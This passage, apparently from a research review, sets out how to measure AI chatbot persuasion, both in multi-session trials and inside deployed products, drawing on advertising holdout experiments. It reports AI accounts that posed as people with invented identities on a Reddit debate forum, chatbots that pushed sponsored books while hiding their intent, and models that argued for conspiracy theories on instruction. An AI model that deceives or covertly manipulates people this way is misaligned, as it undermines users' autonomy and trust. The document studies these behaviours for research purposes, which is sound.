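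The replies should be equally long too. A model with a record of the person may write more, and longer, more informative replies persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed word limits only loosely, so they reset the limit every day with the formula

new target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the sample already collected and M is the average length so far. If researchers want 250 words and the first half of the sample averaged 270, the target for the second half is 230.

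### Which side the chatbot takes

Software should also choose at random whether the chatbot argues for or against the policy. The persuasive effect is then half the difference between the final ratings of people who heard the case for it and those who heard the case against. If memory makes everyone more favorable to the policy whichever side the chatbot argues, that change cancels out. Researchers can therefore compare memory with no memory directly, without the large neutral groups that a two-by-two design requires.

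Randomly assigning the direction of persuasion also has an ethical advantage. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) explains that researchers did this in the election experiments to avoid shifting opinion overall.

In other studies, including Kalla's and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), the AI argues against whatever the participant believes. This is closer to what a campaign would do, but it makes a neutral group essential. People who gave an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower one next time even if nobody argues with them, and researchers could mistake this drop for persuasion.

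### How many people, and at what cost

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, first ratings predict half the variation in ratings twelve weeks later, and three quarters of recruits finish. The sample-size formula then gives the smallest differences the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Question | People compared | Smallest detectable difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Do twelve sessions do more than one? | 1,800 and 1,800 | 2.0 |
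| Does memory strengthen persuasion? | 1,800 and 1,800 | 2.0 |
| Does it matter how four sessions are spaced? | 900 and 900 | 2.8 |
| Do twelve sessions still do more than one six months later? | 1,350 and 1,350 | 2.5 |
| Does memory make repetition more effective? | four groups of 600 | 4.9 |

The six-month figure assumes that three quarters of the finishers answer again and that first ratings predict 40% of the variation by then.

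If one session moves opinion by 10 pp, the trial could detect whether twelve sessions move it by 12 pp or more. It could not detect a gain as small as the 0.43 pp that profiles added in the British experiments, because that would require about 38,000 people to finish the trial in each group.

Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour. At that rate, a half-hour questionnaire, twelve sessions and three ten-minute surveys would cost $100 per person, and a bonus for finishing might add $20. Assuming people who quit do so halfway through, at about $50 each, payments would total about $1.03 million. A recruitment company's fee of a third of that would bring the total to nearly $1.4 million, before salaries. Running the model for about 105,000 chats would add much less, $52,500 even at 50 cents per chat.

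Most of this expense comes from detecting small effects of personalization. A sensible first step would be a trial that compared only one session with twelve and aimed to detect a difference of 5 pp. It would need about 750 recruits and $100,000. It would miss a small gain from repetition, but it could show whether twelve conversations have at least one and a half times the effect of one.

The assumption about dropout is slightly optimistic. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of people finished. If 11% of the remaining participants dropped out every four weeks, about 70% would be left after twelve weeks.

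### Measuring before, during and after

Participants should rate the issue a week before the first session, at the end of week 12, and again one and six months later. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces noise. Hackenburg and colleagues used the mean of three ratings on a 0 to 100 scale.

A random half of participants should also rate the issue before and after every session. The rating before a session shows how much of last week's shift remains, and the change from that rating to the one after the session shows how much the new conversation added. A single rating at the end would mix the two. In the twelve-session group, about 900 finishers would give these ratings each week, which is enough to estimate the effect after each session with a standard error of about 0.7 pp.

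The same ratings would help to measure how much familiarity with a chatbot adds to its persuasiveness. After week 1, the twelve-session group has heard one set of arguments from a chatbot that is new to its members. After week 12, the one-session group has also heard one set of arguments, but from a chatbot its members have used for three months. If the effect on the one-session group is clearly larger, familiarity probably makes the AI more persuasive, although news and dropout between the two dates could also contribute.

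Asking participants to rate an issue every week may change their ratings. Some will repeat an earlier rating to seem consistent, and others will start to follow the issue in the news. The trial can check for this by comparing the participants who answer weekly with the half who rate the issue only at the main surveys. If the effect in each dose group is the same in both halves, the weekly questions did little to distort it.

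Moore and colleagues asked participants to rate the issue after every message. In 84 conversations with GPT-5, roughly half of the participants barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed. Researchers who stopped such a conversation early would overestimate its effect, so every session in a dose trial should run to its planned length before participants rate the issue.

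### Letting some people choose

Paid participants will sit through arguments they would avoid outside the study. So in the choice group, the chatbot offers to discuss the assigned issue each week, but the person can pick another subject instead. Uptake is the share of people who accept the offer.

Researchers can estimate the effect on people who accept by dividing the average effect in the whole choice group by uptake, the share who accept at least once. They should not simply compare people who accept with people who decline, because the two groups probably differ. If uptake is 20% and the average effect is 1.6 pp, the effect among those who accept is 8 pp, provided that the offer itself changes nobody's mind. With 1,500 finishers, this method could detect an effect of about 7.7 pp or more at 20% uptake, or 3.1 pp or more at 50%.

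A cheaper addition is to ask all participants at the start which subjects they would most like to discuss. Researchers can then check whether the assigned sessions had different effects on people who would have picked the issue and people who would have avoided it. Stated preferences poorly predict what people choose to discuss with a real chatbot, so this question works best alongside the choice group.

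### Randomizing again at every session

Health researchers often use micro-randomized trials, which randomize the same person many times. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily reminder to take medication. If software randomizes each day whether a person gets the reminder, a four-month study includes more than 100 randomizations per person.

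A 60-day trial described in *Personalizing digital mental health* randomly assigned participants each day to one of six kinds of supportive text message or no message, and to one of three times of day. Participants rated their mood on a scale from 1 to 9 three hours later. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's mood after different kinds of message, which removes much of the variation between people. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a review, notes that this kind of design can require a smaller sample than a full factorial experiment.

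In the persuasion trial, software could decide before each persuasive session whether the chatbot relies on statistics or personal stories. The 900 people in the twelve-session group who give weekly ratings would provide 10,800 sessions. If about 16 points of random variation remain after adjusting for the rating before each session, researchers could detect a difference of 0.9 pp between the two styles. They could also compare early and late weeks. The protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* plans the same comparison to see whether people get used to reminders or tire of them.

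According to *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, micro-randomized trials answer questions about short-term effects, such as what happens in the next three hours. Measuring effects months later requires other designs. This limit matters more for opinions because they carry over from one session to the next. Someone persuaded by a story in week 3 arrives in week 4 with a different opinion, and by week 12 almost everyone has heard a mixture of both styles. The trial should therefore keep the number of persuasive sessions and the kind of personalization fixed for each person.

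To randomize people repeatedly, researchers also need to know how often the occasion arises. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* starts with an ordinary four-week trial to measure how often the conditions for a prompt occur and how often people respond. The researchers will then use those figures to set the randomization probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomized trial. A study of covert persuasion could use a similar first stage to count how often the target issue comes up.

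### Dropout that differs between groups

Some participants who would stay in the trial after one argument about a policy may quit if they receive twelve. If the most irritated people leave the twelve-session group, measuring only those who remain will make repetition look more effective than it is.

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much uneven dropout could change the result. Suppose 80% of the one-session group finish but only 75% of the twelve-session group do. Then five of every 80 one-session finishers, or one in sixteen, would have quit if they had been assigned twelve sessions. Researchers can't tell which ones, so they calculate the difference between the groups at two extremes. They first leave out the sixteenth of one-session finishers who moved furthest in the direction the chatbot argued, then put those people back and leave out the sixteenth who moved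 least.

If the heavier schedule never keeps anyone in the trial who would have left the lighter one, the true difference for people who would finish either schedule lies between the two results, apart from sampling error. With the variation assumed above, each removal changes the difference by about 2.8 percentage points, so an estimate of 4 points becomes a range from 1.2 to 6.8. If completion differs by only one percentage point, the range is about 3.3 to 4.7.

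The bounds are informative only when the gap in dropout is small. In two of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons of AI and human persuaders, dropout differed significantly between conditions, but overall dropout was 5% or less and the bounds on the AI's lead stayed above zero. Over twelve weeks, preventing dropout matters more than correcting for it. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders a day but excluded anyone who missed a session. A dose trial should instead keep paying participants to answer the surveys after they miss a session, and analyze them in the group that software assigned them to.

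### Participants who guess the purpose

After the fourth argument about rent control, most participants will know what the study is about. They may then give the answer they think the researchers want, or resist because they feel manipulated.

The evidence on how much disclosure weakens persuasion is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. The disclosure card in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by contrast, reduced persuasion on every issue, by at least 2 points. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI was especially persuasive, so the effect had more room to shrink. A loss of a few points is compatible with both studies.

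Researchers can disguise the later surveys as unrelated studies, as in the follow-up on support for Ukraine. They can also measure how much participants' wish to please them affects the ratings. Just before the final rating, software could tell a random fifth of participants that the researchers expect the conversations to have changed people's minds. If this doesn't change their ratings, a wish to please probably explains little of the result.

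The long follow-up makes it harder to be honest with participants. Revealing everything in week 12 means the later surveys measure persuasion followed by a warning, but if researchers wait six months, people spend that time with opinions that an experiment gave them. The best compromise is to tell participants at the start that the AI may argue for a position, restrict it to accurate claims, and explain the rest after the last survey. Late corrections can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a correction reversed the effect of conversations promoting a conspiracy theory.

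### Models that change during the trial

A developer could update the model halfway through a trial, for example in week 6. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, several leading models argued for conspiracy theories when told to, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Switching from a model that complies to one that refuses would end the persuasion early, and a smaller change could be mistaken for wear-out from repeated exposure.

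The safest remedy is an open model that the researchers run themselves. Kirk and colleagues used one, but they note that it was far smaller than the leading systems. A fixed, dated version of a commercial model is more persuasive, but the developer must agree to keep it available. Researchers should send either kind of model the same test questions every week to catch unannounced changes. They should also enroll people in batches over several months, so that session 6 falls on a different date for each batch. This makes it easier to distinguish the effect of repetition from that of an update or a big news story.

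In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticize experiments that treat a chatbot as a uniform stimulus and measure only a short-term change in attitude. In transcripts of an earlier experiment, they found people who dismissed the AI as gullible or naive. A randomized trial can still estimate the average effect of a given model and set of instructions, even though every conversation differs. But their criticism is a good reason to ask participants beforehand what they think the AI knows and whose interests it serves, and to read the transcripts of people whose attitudes did not change.

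### Opinions and actions

The trial described so far measures opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page and enter their name and email address. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

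The persuasive chat raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral chat in the first study (8,000 participants) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 participants). In the first study, the persuasive chat also led participants to give an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organization behind the petition.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first study, telling the AI to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but raised signing by about as much as the others did (12 points against 13). In the second study, the same instruction was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others was the best for signatures, at 23.7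 points.

The correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. These low correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because noise in the estimated effects pulls a correlation toward zero and, with so few conditions, the rough 95% intervals are wide (−0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8). The reversal for the information strategy is stronger evidence because it appeared in a direct comparison of randomized groups.

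In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. The AI seems to have persuaded some non-supporters and prompted some existing supporters to sign.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found a similar split outside politics. They randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI usually advised people to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and understanding of economics largely unchanged.

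A trial that measures only attitudes could reach the wrong conclusion about repetition. Opinions might level off after the third session while later sessions still lead more people to act on them. Such a trial could also favor the wrong kind of personalization if memory helps an AI choose when to ask for a signature but not which argument to make.

The remedy is to include people who already agree with the position, and to end week 12 with a real choice, such as petitions on both sides of the issue. People can sign a petition only once, so researchers can't use signatures to track the effect week by week. If about half of participants sign, comparing two groups of 1,800 people could detect a difference as small as 4.7 percentage points. That threshold is coarse, but it is well below the effect of one conversation in either petition study.

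### Simulated participants

Language models can also stand in for the participants, which would cut the cost of a trial to almost nothing. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same information that people received in a survey experiment on how accurate claims seem. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but they did not consistently match the size of those effects or the differences between groups of people.

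A broader test had worse results. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), half of the simulated results missed or reversed an effect that the human study had found. 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and they were more often too large than too small.

Realistic answers from an LLM are weak evidence that it can estimate treatment effects accurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared LLM simulations with experiments whose results were already known. Some LLMs produced answers as realistic as those of statistical models trained on human data, but their errors in estimating the effects were roughly twice as large.

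Simulated people may also be too agreeable, which is an especially serious flaw in persuasion research. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

Moore and colleagues compared simulated and human participants message by message. An ordinary model playing a participant scored 65 out of 100 for how human its responses and changes of opinion looked, while records of real people scored 80. The model was also too easily persuaded by a naive persuader. They then built a simulator that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates them after each argument, and it scored 81. Because another language model did the scoring, this result shows that the simulator looks human but doesn't show that it can predict how far a particular person will change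 their opinion. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuader performed best.

Researchers can still use stand-ins before a trial to check that the chatbot argues the assigned side, keeps to the target length and doesn't refuse. They should then run a pilot with people. Akbulut and colleagues ran one with 119 people and changed the AI's instructions after noticing that it sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation.

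Simulations of repeated exposure are the hardest to check. Researchers can compare a simulator's predictions for single conversations with tens of thousands of human results, but they have almost no such data for twelve conversations on one issue. A language model also has no equivalent of the week between sessions, when a person would forget some of what was said. If researchers give it the full transcript of every earlier chat, nothing is lost, and if they give it a summary, they have decided what is lost. They would therefore have to specify how much of each shift in opinion lasts from week to week, which is one of the main things a human trial would measure.

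## Measuring influence inside deployed products

Researchers can pay volunteers to talk to a chatbot in a trial. An AI company can instead run randomized experiments on millions of people who use its assistant for their own reasons. Advertising platforms have run similar experiments on their own users for years, and most of their methods would work in a chatbot with small changes.

### Holdout groups

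A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who don't receive a feature or message, so that researchers can measure its effect on everyone else. Meta uses one in its lift studies, which compare people eligible to see an ad with people who are kept from seeing it. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction based on advertisers' bids and predictions of how the user will respond. If the ad under study wins and the user is in the holdout group, the software removes the ad just before display and shows the runner-up. The holdout group therefore sees what everyone would have seen without the campaign.

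Many people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't log in or because other ads win the auctions. Those who do see it differ from those who don't, so researchers analyze results by assignment rather than by exposure, comparing everyone in the test group with everyone in the holdout group.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) covers 15 Facebook experiments. In one example, a retailer ran a two-week campaign, and Facebook randomly assigned 70% of 25.5 million users to the test group and 30% to the holdout group. In the test group, 0.045% of people bought something online, compared with 0.033% in the holdout group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points.

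Only 37% of the test group saw an ad. The ads could not affect the other 63%, who diluted the average effect. Dividing 0.012 by 0.37 gives the effect on people who saw the ads, about 0.033 percentage points. Those people bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without the ads the rate would have been about 0.046%. The ads raised their purchases by 73%, with an interval from 49% to 103%.

An AI company could keep a random 5% of accounts on a version of its assistant without memory, without sponsored recommendations or without the latest model. It would then compare all the accounts in each group, including people who never ask for a recommendation. Outcomes are harder to measure than in advertising, where retailers put code on their checkout pages that reports purchases to Facebook. No such code exists for opinions or votes, so the company would need short polls inside the product, like those Meta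 already uses to study how ads affect people's views of a brand.

### Ghost ads

Dividing an estimated effect by the share of people exposed corrects its size but does not remove the noise from unexposed people, who can make up 97% or more of the sample. Dropping them from both groups would remove that noise, but researchers can't see who in the holdout group would have been exposed.

Substitute ads, like those in the Yahoo experiment with three million past customers of a retailer, can identify the people in the control group who would have seen the real ad. But they cost money, and they fail when software picks the audience for each ad. In *Ghost Ads*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) imagine a campaign for expensive shoes that uses a sea turtle charity's ad as the substitute. The platform learns to show the shoe ad to people who like fashion and the charity's ad to people who like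 nature, so the two audiences would buy different numbers of shoes even without any ads.

In the "ghost ad" method, the platform records each time someone in the holdout group would have seen the ad, and shows that person the next ad in line instead. Researchers can then compare people who saw the ad with people in the holdout group who would have seen it.

A website sometimes rejects the ad that the platform picks, so the platform can't be sure who would have seen it. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran a simulated auction for both the test and control groups before the real one, and compared everyone for whom the ad won the simulation. They tried this at Google with a retailer that advertised to people who had already looked at its products. In the test group, 99.9% of the people for whom the ad won the simulation saw an ad. The campaign raised site visits by 17% and purchases by 11%.

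Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new model's answers about rent control change people's opinions. Its software could flag the first message in which a user of either the old or the new model raises rent control, before the model answers. For a more sensitive test, the company could have both models answer that message, show the user only one answer, and compare only users for whom the two answers differed in slant.

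Flagging could make the test much more precise. Suppose ten million users are split evenly between the models, 2% of them answer a poll, their answers have an SD of 30 points, and 5% bring up rent control. Comparing everyone who answers would give 80% power to detect an average shift of 0.38 pp, equivalent to 7.5 pp among those who brought up the subject. Comparing only the flagged users would let the company detect a shift of 1.7 pp in that group.

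Only the first flagged message gives a fair comparison, because the answer to it can change what users ask next. Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising, where a platform shows someone a different number of ads once an ad has changed what that person does.

### Why usage logs are not enough

A company could skip the experiment and use its logs to compare people who discussed rent control with similar people who didn't. Advertisers often estimate the effects of ads this way, and the Facebook experiments provide a way to check the results. Gordon and colleagues ignored the holdout group in each of the 15 experiments and tried to recover the true effect from the test group alone.

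In the retailer's campaign, 0.079% of the people who saw an ad bought something, compared with 0.025% of those who didn't. The ads appeared to raise purchases by 216%, about three times the true figure. (The working paper gives 316%, but that is the first rate as a percentage of the second, not the increase.) Comparing people of the same age and gender didn't reduce the error, giving an estimate of 222%.

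For one campaign, some methods that used the richest data came close to the true effect. For another campaign, the true increase was 2.4% and the closest estimate was 1,306%. For a third, almost every method underestimated the effect. In half of the studies, the estimates were off by a factor of three regardless of the method.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The table compares the median increases.

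| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Matching similar users | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

In the version Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer published in 2023, the median errors were 115, 107 and 62 percentage points. The researchers blame missing data more than weak models. To correct for who sees an ad, Facebook would have to store the details of each auction, and it probably runs billions of auctions a day.

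An AI company may find it even harder than Facebook does to measure influence from its own records. Facebook's software selects who sees an ad, so the information behind that selection at least passes through Facebook's computers. Chatbot users choose what to ask about. Someone might ask about rent control because a landlord raised the rent or a friend mentioned it, and the company may have no record of the reason. Its logs can show how often a subject comes up and how the model answers, but they are a poor guide to how much those answers change users' minds.

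### Comparing two messages

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare two ads without a holdout group. Software randomly makes each person eligible for ad A or ad B, but the targeting system then chooses which eligible people see each ad. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) report testing 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers.

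Differences between two ads' audiences can reverse a result. Suppose 10% of nature lovers and 2% of everyone else click on ad A, while 9% and 1% click on ad B. Ad A does better with both groups. But if nature lovers are 20% of A's audience and 80% of B's, A's overall click rate is 3.6% and B's is 7.4%.

Giving each ad its own holdout group, as the Detroit test did, doesn't solve the problem. It makes the estimated effect of each ad correct for the people that ad reached, but the two ads still reached different people.

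Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, compared the groups in ad experiments on the company's platforms using 86 user characteristics. Only 0.16% of the differences between groups were larger than 0.2 SD in 3,204 lift studies, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests. The researchers say the imbalance in A/B tests is intentional, since advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with the audience that Meta finds for it.

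They also found no imbalance in tests where both ads had identical settings for audience, budget, bidding and placement, but that evidence comes from only 20 advertisers' tests and one of their own. Braun and Schwartz argue that balance on visible traits such as age and gender isn't enough, because targeting depends on traits that advertisers can't see. Meta's check is stronger because it includes the 72 numbers Meta's system uses to describe each user for targeting, but outsiders can't repeat it.

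Academic researchers have often missed the problem. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published studies that used these tools and finds that most were wrongly presented as randomized experiments.

An assistant that learns to give some users statistics and others personal stories would create the same difficulty. Stories might seem more persuasive only because the assistant gives them mostly to people who are easily persuaded. To compare the two styles, the company would have to randomize which one each user gets.

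### Removing political ads before an election

The best existing model for measuring political influence on a platform is an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, described in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and, for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In another Facebook group, they removed only ads targeted with data the advertiser had supplied. About three quarters of participants completed the final survey.

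The average Facebook user in the control group saw 132 political ads over the study period. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of many real exposures, which a test of a single ad can't measure.

Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, belief that the election was legitimate, participation, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump. The confidence intervals excluded effects above 0.043 SD on the first four, 0.69 percentage points on turnout and 0.024 SD on opinions of Trump. (The article gives the turnout figure as 0.0069 percentage points, but it records turnout as a share, so 0.0069 means 0.69 points.) Official records of voting and donations gave similar results to the survey.

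The ads may still have been worth their cost to campaigns. The intervals include effects of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, and an earlier study estimated about six for television ads. Even an experiment of this size could not show whether the ads were cost-effective, a problem Lewis and Rao also found in retail.

The result also provides little evidence about persuasive chatbots. Only 26% of the presidential ads that the control group saw were meant to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and most ads reached the party's own supporters. Few voters were still undecided in the last weeks of a heavily covered election.

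However, the design would transfer well to AI assistants. For six weeks before an election, an assistant could give a random half of consenting users links to a range of news sources when they ask political questions, and answer the other half as usual. Researchers could then compare the two groups' opinions, and use official records to compare their turnout.

### When users influence one another

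A holdout test assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect another, but people who change their minds talk to their friends, some of whom are in the holdout group.

Suppose an assistant directly shifts its users' opinions by 1 pp, and spillover shifts everyone's opinion by a fifth of the average direct shift in the population. If half of the population uses the assistant, the average direct shift is 0.5 pp, so the spillover is 0.1 pp. Opinion rises by 1.1 pp among users and 0.1 pp in the holdout group. The test measures a difference of 1 pp, but giving the assistant to everyone would shift opinion by 1.2 pp. In this example, the test misses the whole spillover, whatever the size of the holdout group. The political ad experiment had the same limitation, because most participants' friends kept seeing the ads.

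A company can capture some of the spillovers between people by randomizing whole regions. It could release a feature in some cities and not in others, then compare everyone in the two sets of cities. The estimate would include spillovers within each city but miss influence that crosses city borders, and a great deal of political argument takes place online between people who live far apart.

Regional tests also need far more people. Residents of the same city share local news and resemble each other, so each additional answer from that city adds less information. If researchers survey m people in each city, and a share ρ of the variation in answers lies between cities, the effective sample size is the number of people surveyed divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 people in each of 200 cities and ρ = 0.01, that divisor is about 11, and the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.38 to 1.2 percentage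 points.

Allcott and colleagues compare the precision of several studies of online political ads. Their own estimate uses individual data and has a standard error of 0.2 votes per 1,000 ad views under the broader definition of a presidential ad. The standard error was about 8 in a study of 853 voting precincts in Florida, but only 0.66 in a study of 189 postal districts in Berlin. The campaigns also differed, so study design doesn't explain the whole gap.

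Another option is to randomize groups of people who know each other. A social network can identify these groups from friend lists. A chatbot company usually can't, but it may know which accounts belong to the same school or workplace. It could give a feature to nobody in some workplaces, to a random half of the staff in others and to everyone in the rest. Comparing staff who didn't get the feature in the half-treated workplaces with staff in the untreated workplaces measures the spillover directly, provided most of the influence stays within each workplace.

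### Predicting slow effects

Companies rarely maintain a holdout group for years, because it means withholding what they think is the better product. To estimate later effects from a short test, researchers can use a surrogate index, which combines several early indicators into a forecast of a later outcome. They fit the forecasting formula on older data that include both the indicators and the outcome, then apply it to everyone in the new test. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average forecasts for the treatment and control groups.

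The method makes two strong assumptions. The early indicators must capture every way the treatment affects the later outcome, and the relation between the indicators and that outcome must be the same in the new test as in the old data.

The first assumption probably doesn't hold for persuasion. Suppose that, in ordinary surveys, people who differ by 10 points on a policy in one month still differ by 7 points nine months later. If an AI conversation has an effect of 4 pp after one month, the formula forecasts 2.8 pp after ten months, but the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest about 1.5 pp. A rating doesn't show how firmly someone holds an opinion, and an opinion that a chatbot has recently changed probably fades faster than one held for years. Researchers could improve the forecast by fitting the formula to the early and late effects of past experiments, but few AI experiments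 have measured both.

Clicks and site visits can also mislead advertisers about how well an ad works. Lewis and colleagues note that someone who searches for "ebay shoes" is very likely to buy shoes on eBay with or without an ad, so a click on the ad predicts a purchase without causing it. In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analyzed 432 experiments in which ads raised site visits by a median of 17% and conversions, such as purchases, by 8%. A company that used visits as a stand-in for conversions would have expected about twice the effect. Likewise, a user who tells a chatbot "good point" may not think or vote differently a month later.

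### Commercial persuasion in chatbots

AI companies have the clearest motive to measure persuasion when they sell advertising, and purchases are much easier to record than opinions. The book-choice experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* show one way to measure persuasion without holding out any users. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they could measure the effect of promotion against chance.

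When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4% who did on an ordinary search page. The chatbot's share was more than twice as high when the researchers told it to persuade, so most of the effect came from the instruction, not the chat format. A company could run this test continuously by randomly switching each paid promotion on or off in every conversation.

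Randomizing products shows how far promotion diverts people from one product to another, but not whether they buy more overall or end up with something worse. To test how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book. Across the five groups, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences. However, with about 400 people per group, the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

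The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by 1.2 points in the search group. A shop could run a similar check by telling some customers about the promotion after they buy and counting how many cancel.

Complaints would be a poor substitute for such tests, because only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was told to persuade, and only 14.6% did when it was also told to hide its intent. The bias is easier to see in transcripts. The persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it was much more likely to attach warnings to unsponsored books. Because sponsorship was random, real differences between the books can't explain this pattern.

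### Consent

The book buyers had agreed to take part in research that might deceive them, but the Reddit users in the experiment described in *How Far Did They Go?* had not. Unidentified outside researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and the accounts debated users without disclosing that they were AI. The experiment stopped after an ethical backlash, and Reddit later authorized the forum's moderators to release the AI's comments.

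More than two thirds of those comments adopted an identity or appealed to the user's identity, and nearly all claimed some kind of authority. People came to the forum to have their views challenged, but they had no way to know that a commenter claiming relevant experience did not exist. Researchers can identify these tactics in the archive, but they can't measure how many minds the tactics changed from the comments alone.

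Participants in the political ad experiment consented to possible changes in their feeds and gave researchers access to their activity data. They did not know the study was about political ads, which made them less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. An ethics board approved the project, and the researchers set a rule in advance for stopping the study if participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

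That experiment also removed persuasion, whereas the one on Reddit added it. Removing it is easier to justify because users see no arguments that the product would not have shown them anyway. A company that already sells sponsored answers can measure their influence by withholding them from some users.

Asking for consent can bias the results, since people who volunteer may respond differently from those who don't. Consent is harder to get in regional tests because they are meant to detect effects on people who never use the product, and researchers can't ask everyone in a city for permission.

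### Who could run or audit the tests

A company's staff can randomize anything and see all the data, but they have little reason to publish evidence that their product sways voters. Outside researchers can build their own chatbot, as Kalla did, but they can't decide which version of a commercial assistant people get. Braun and Schwartz argue that ad platforms lack the incentive to let outsiders separate a message's effect from the effect of targeting.

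Joint projects can protect academics' independence, but they can also be slow. In the political ad experiment, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Allcott and colleagues published their results in March 2026, more than five years after the election. An AI company would replace the model under study many times over a similar period.

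Independent auditors could work faster if companies gave them access. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* recommends that they examine a shopping assistant's behavior and its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model. For political influence, they could check a company's holdout tests without reading private conversations. If people were assigned to groups at random, about 5% of the differences between the groups' characteristics before the test should be statistically significant. Burtch and colleagues found 5% in Meta's lift studies and 25% in its A/B tests.

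Auditors would also need the analysis plan for each test, filed before the test began, and a list of every test the company started. Without the list, a company could run twenty tests and publish the one with the smallest effect.
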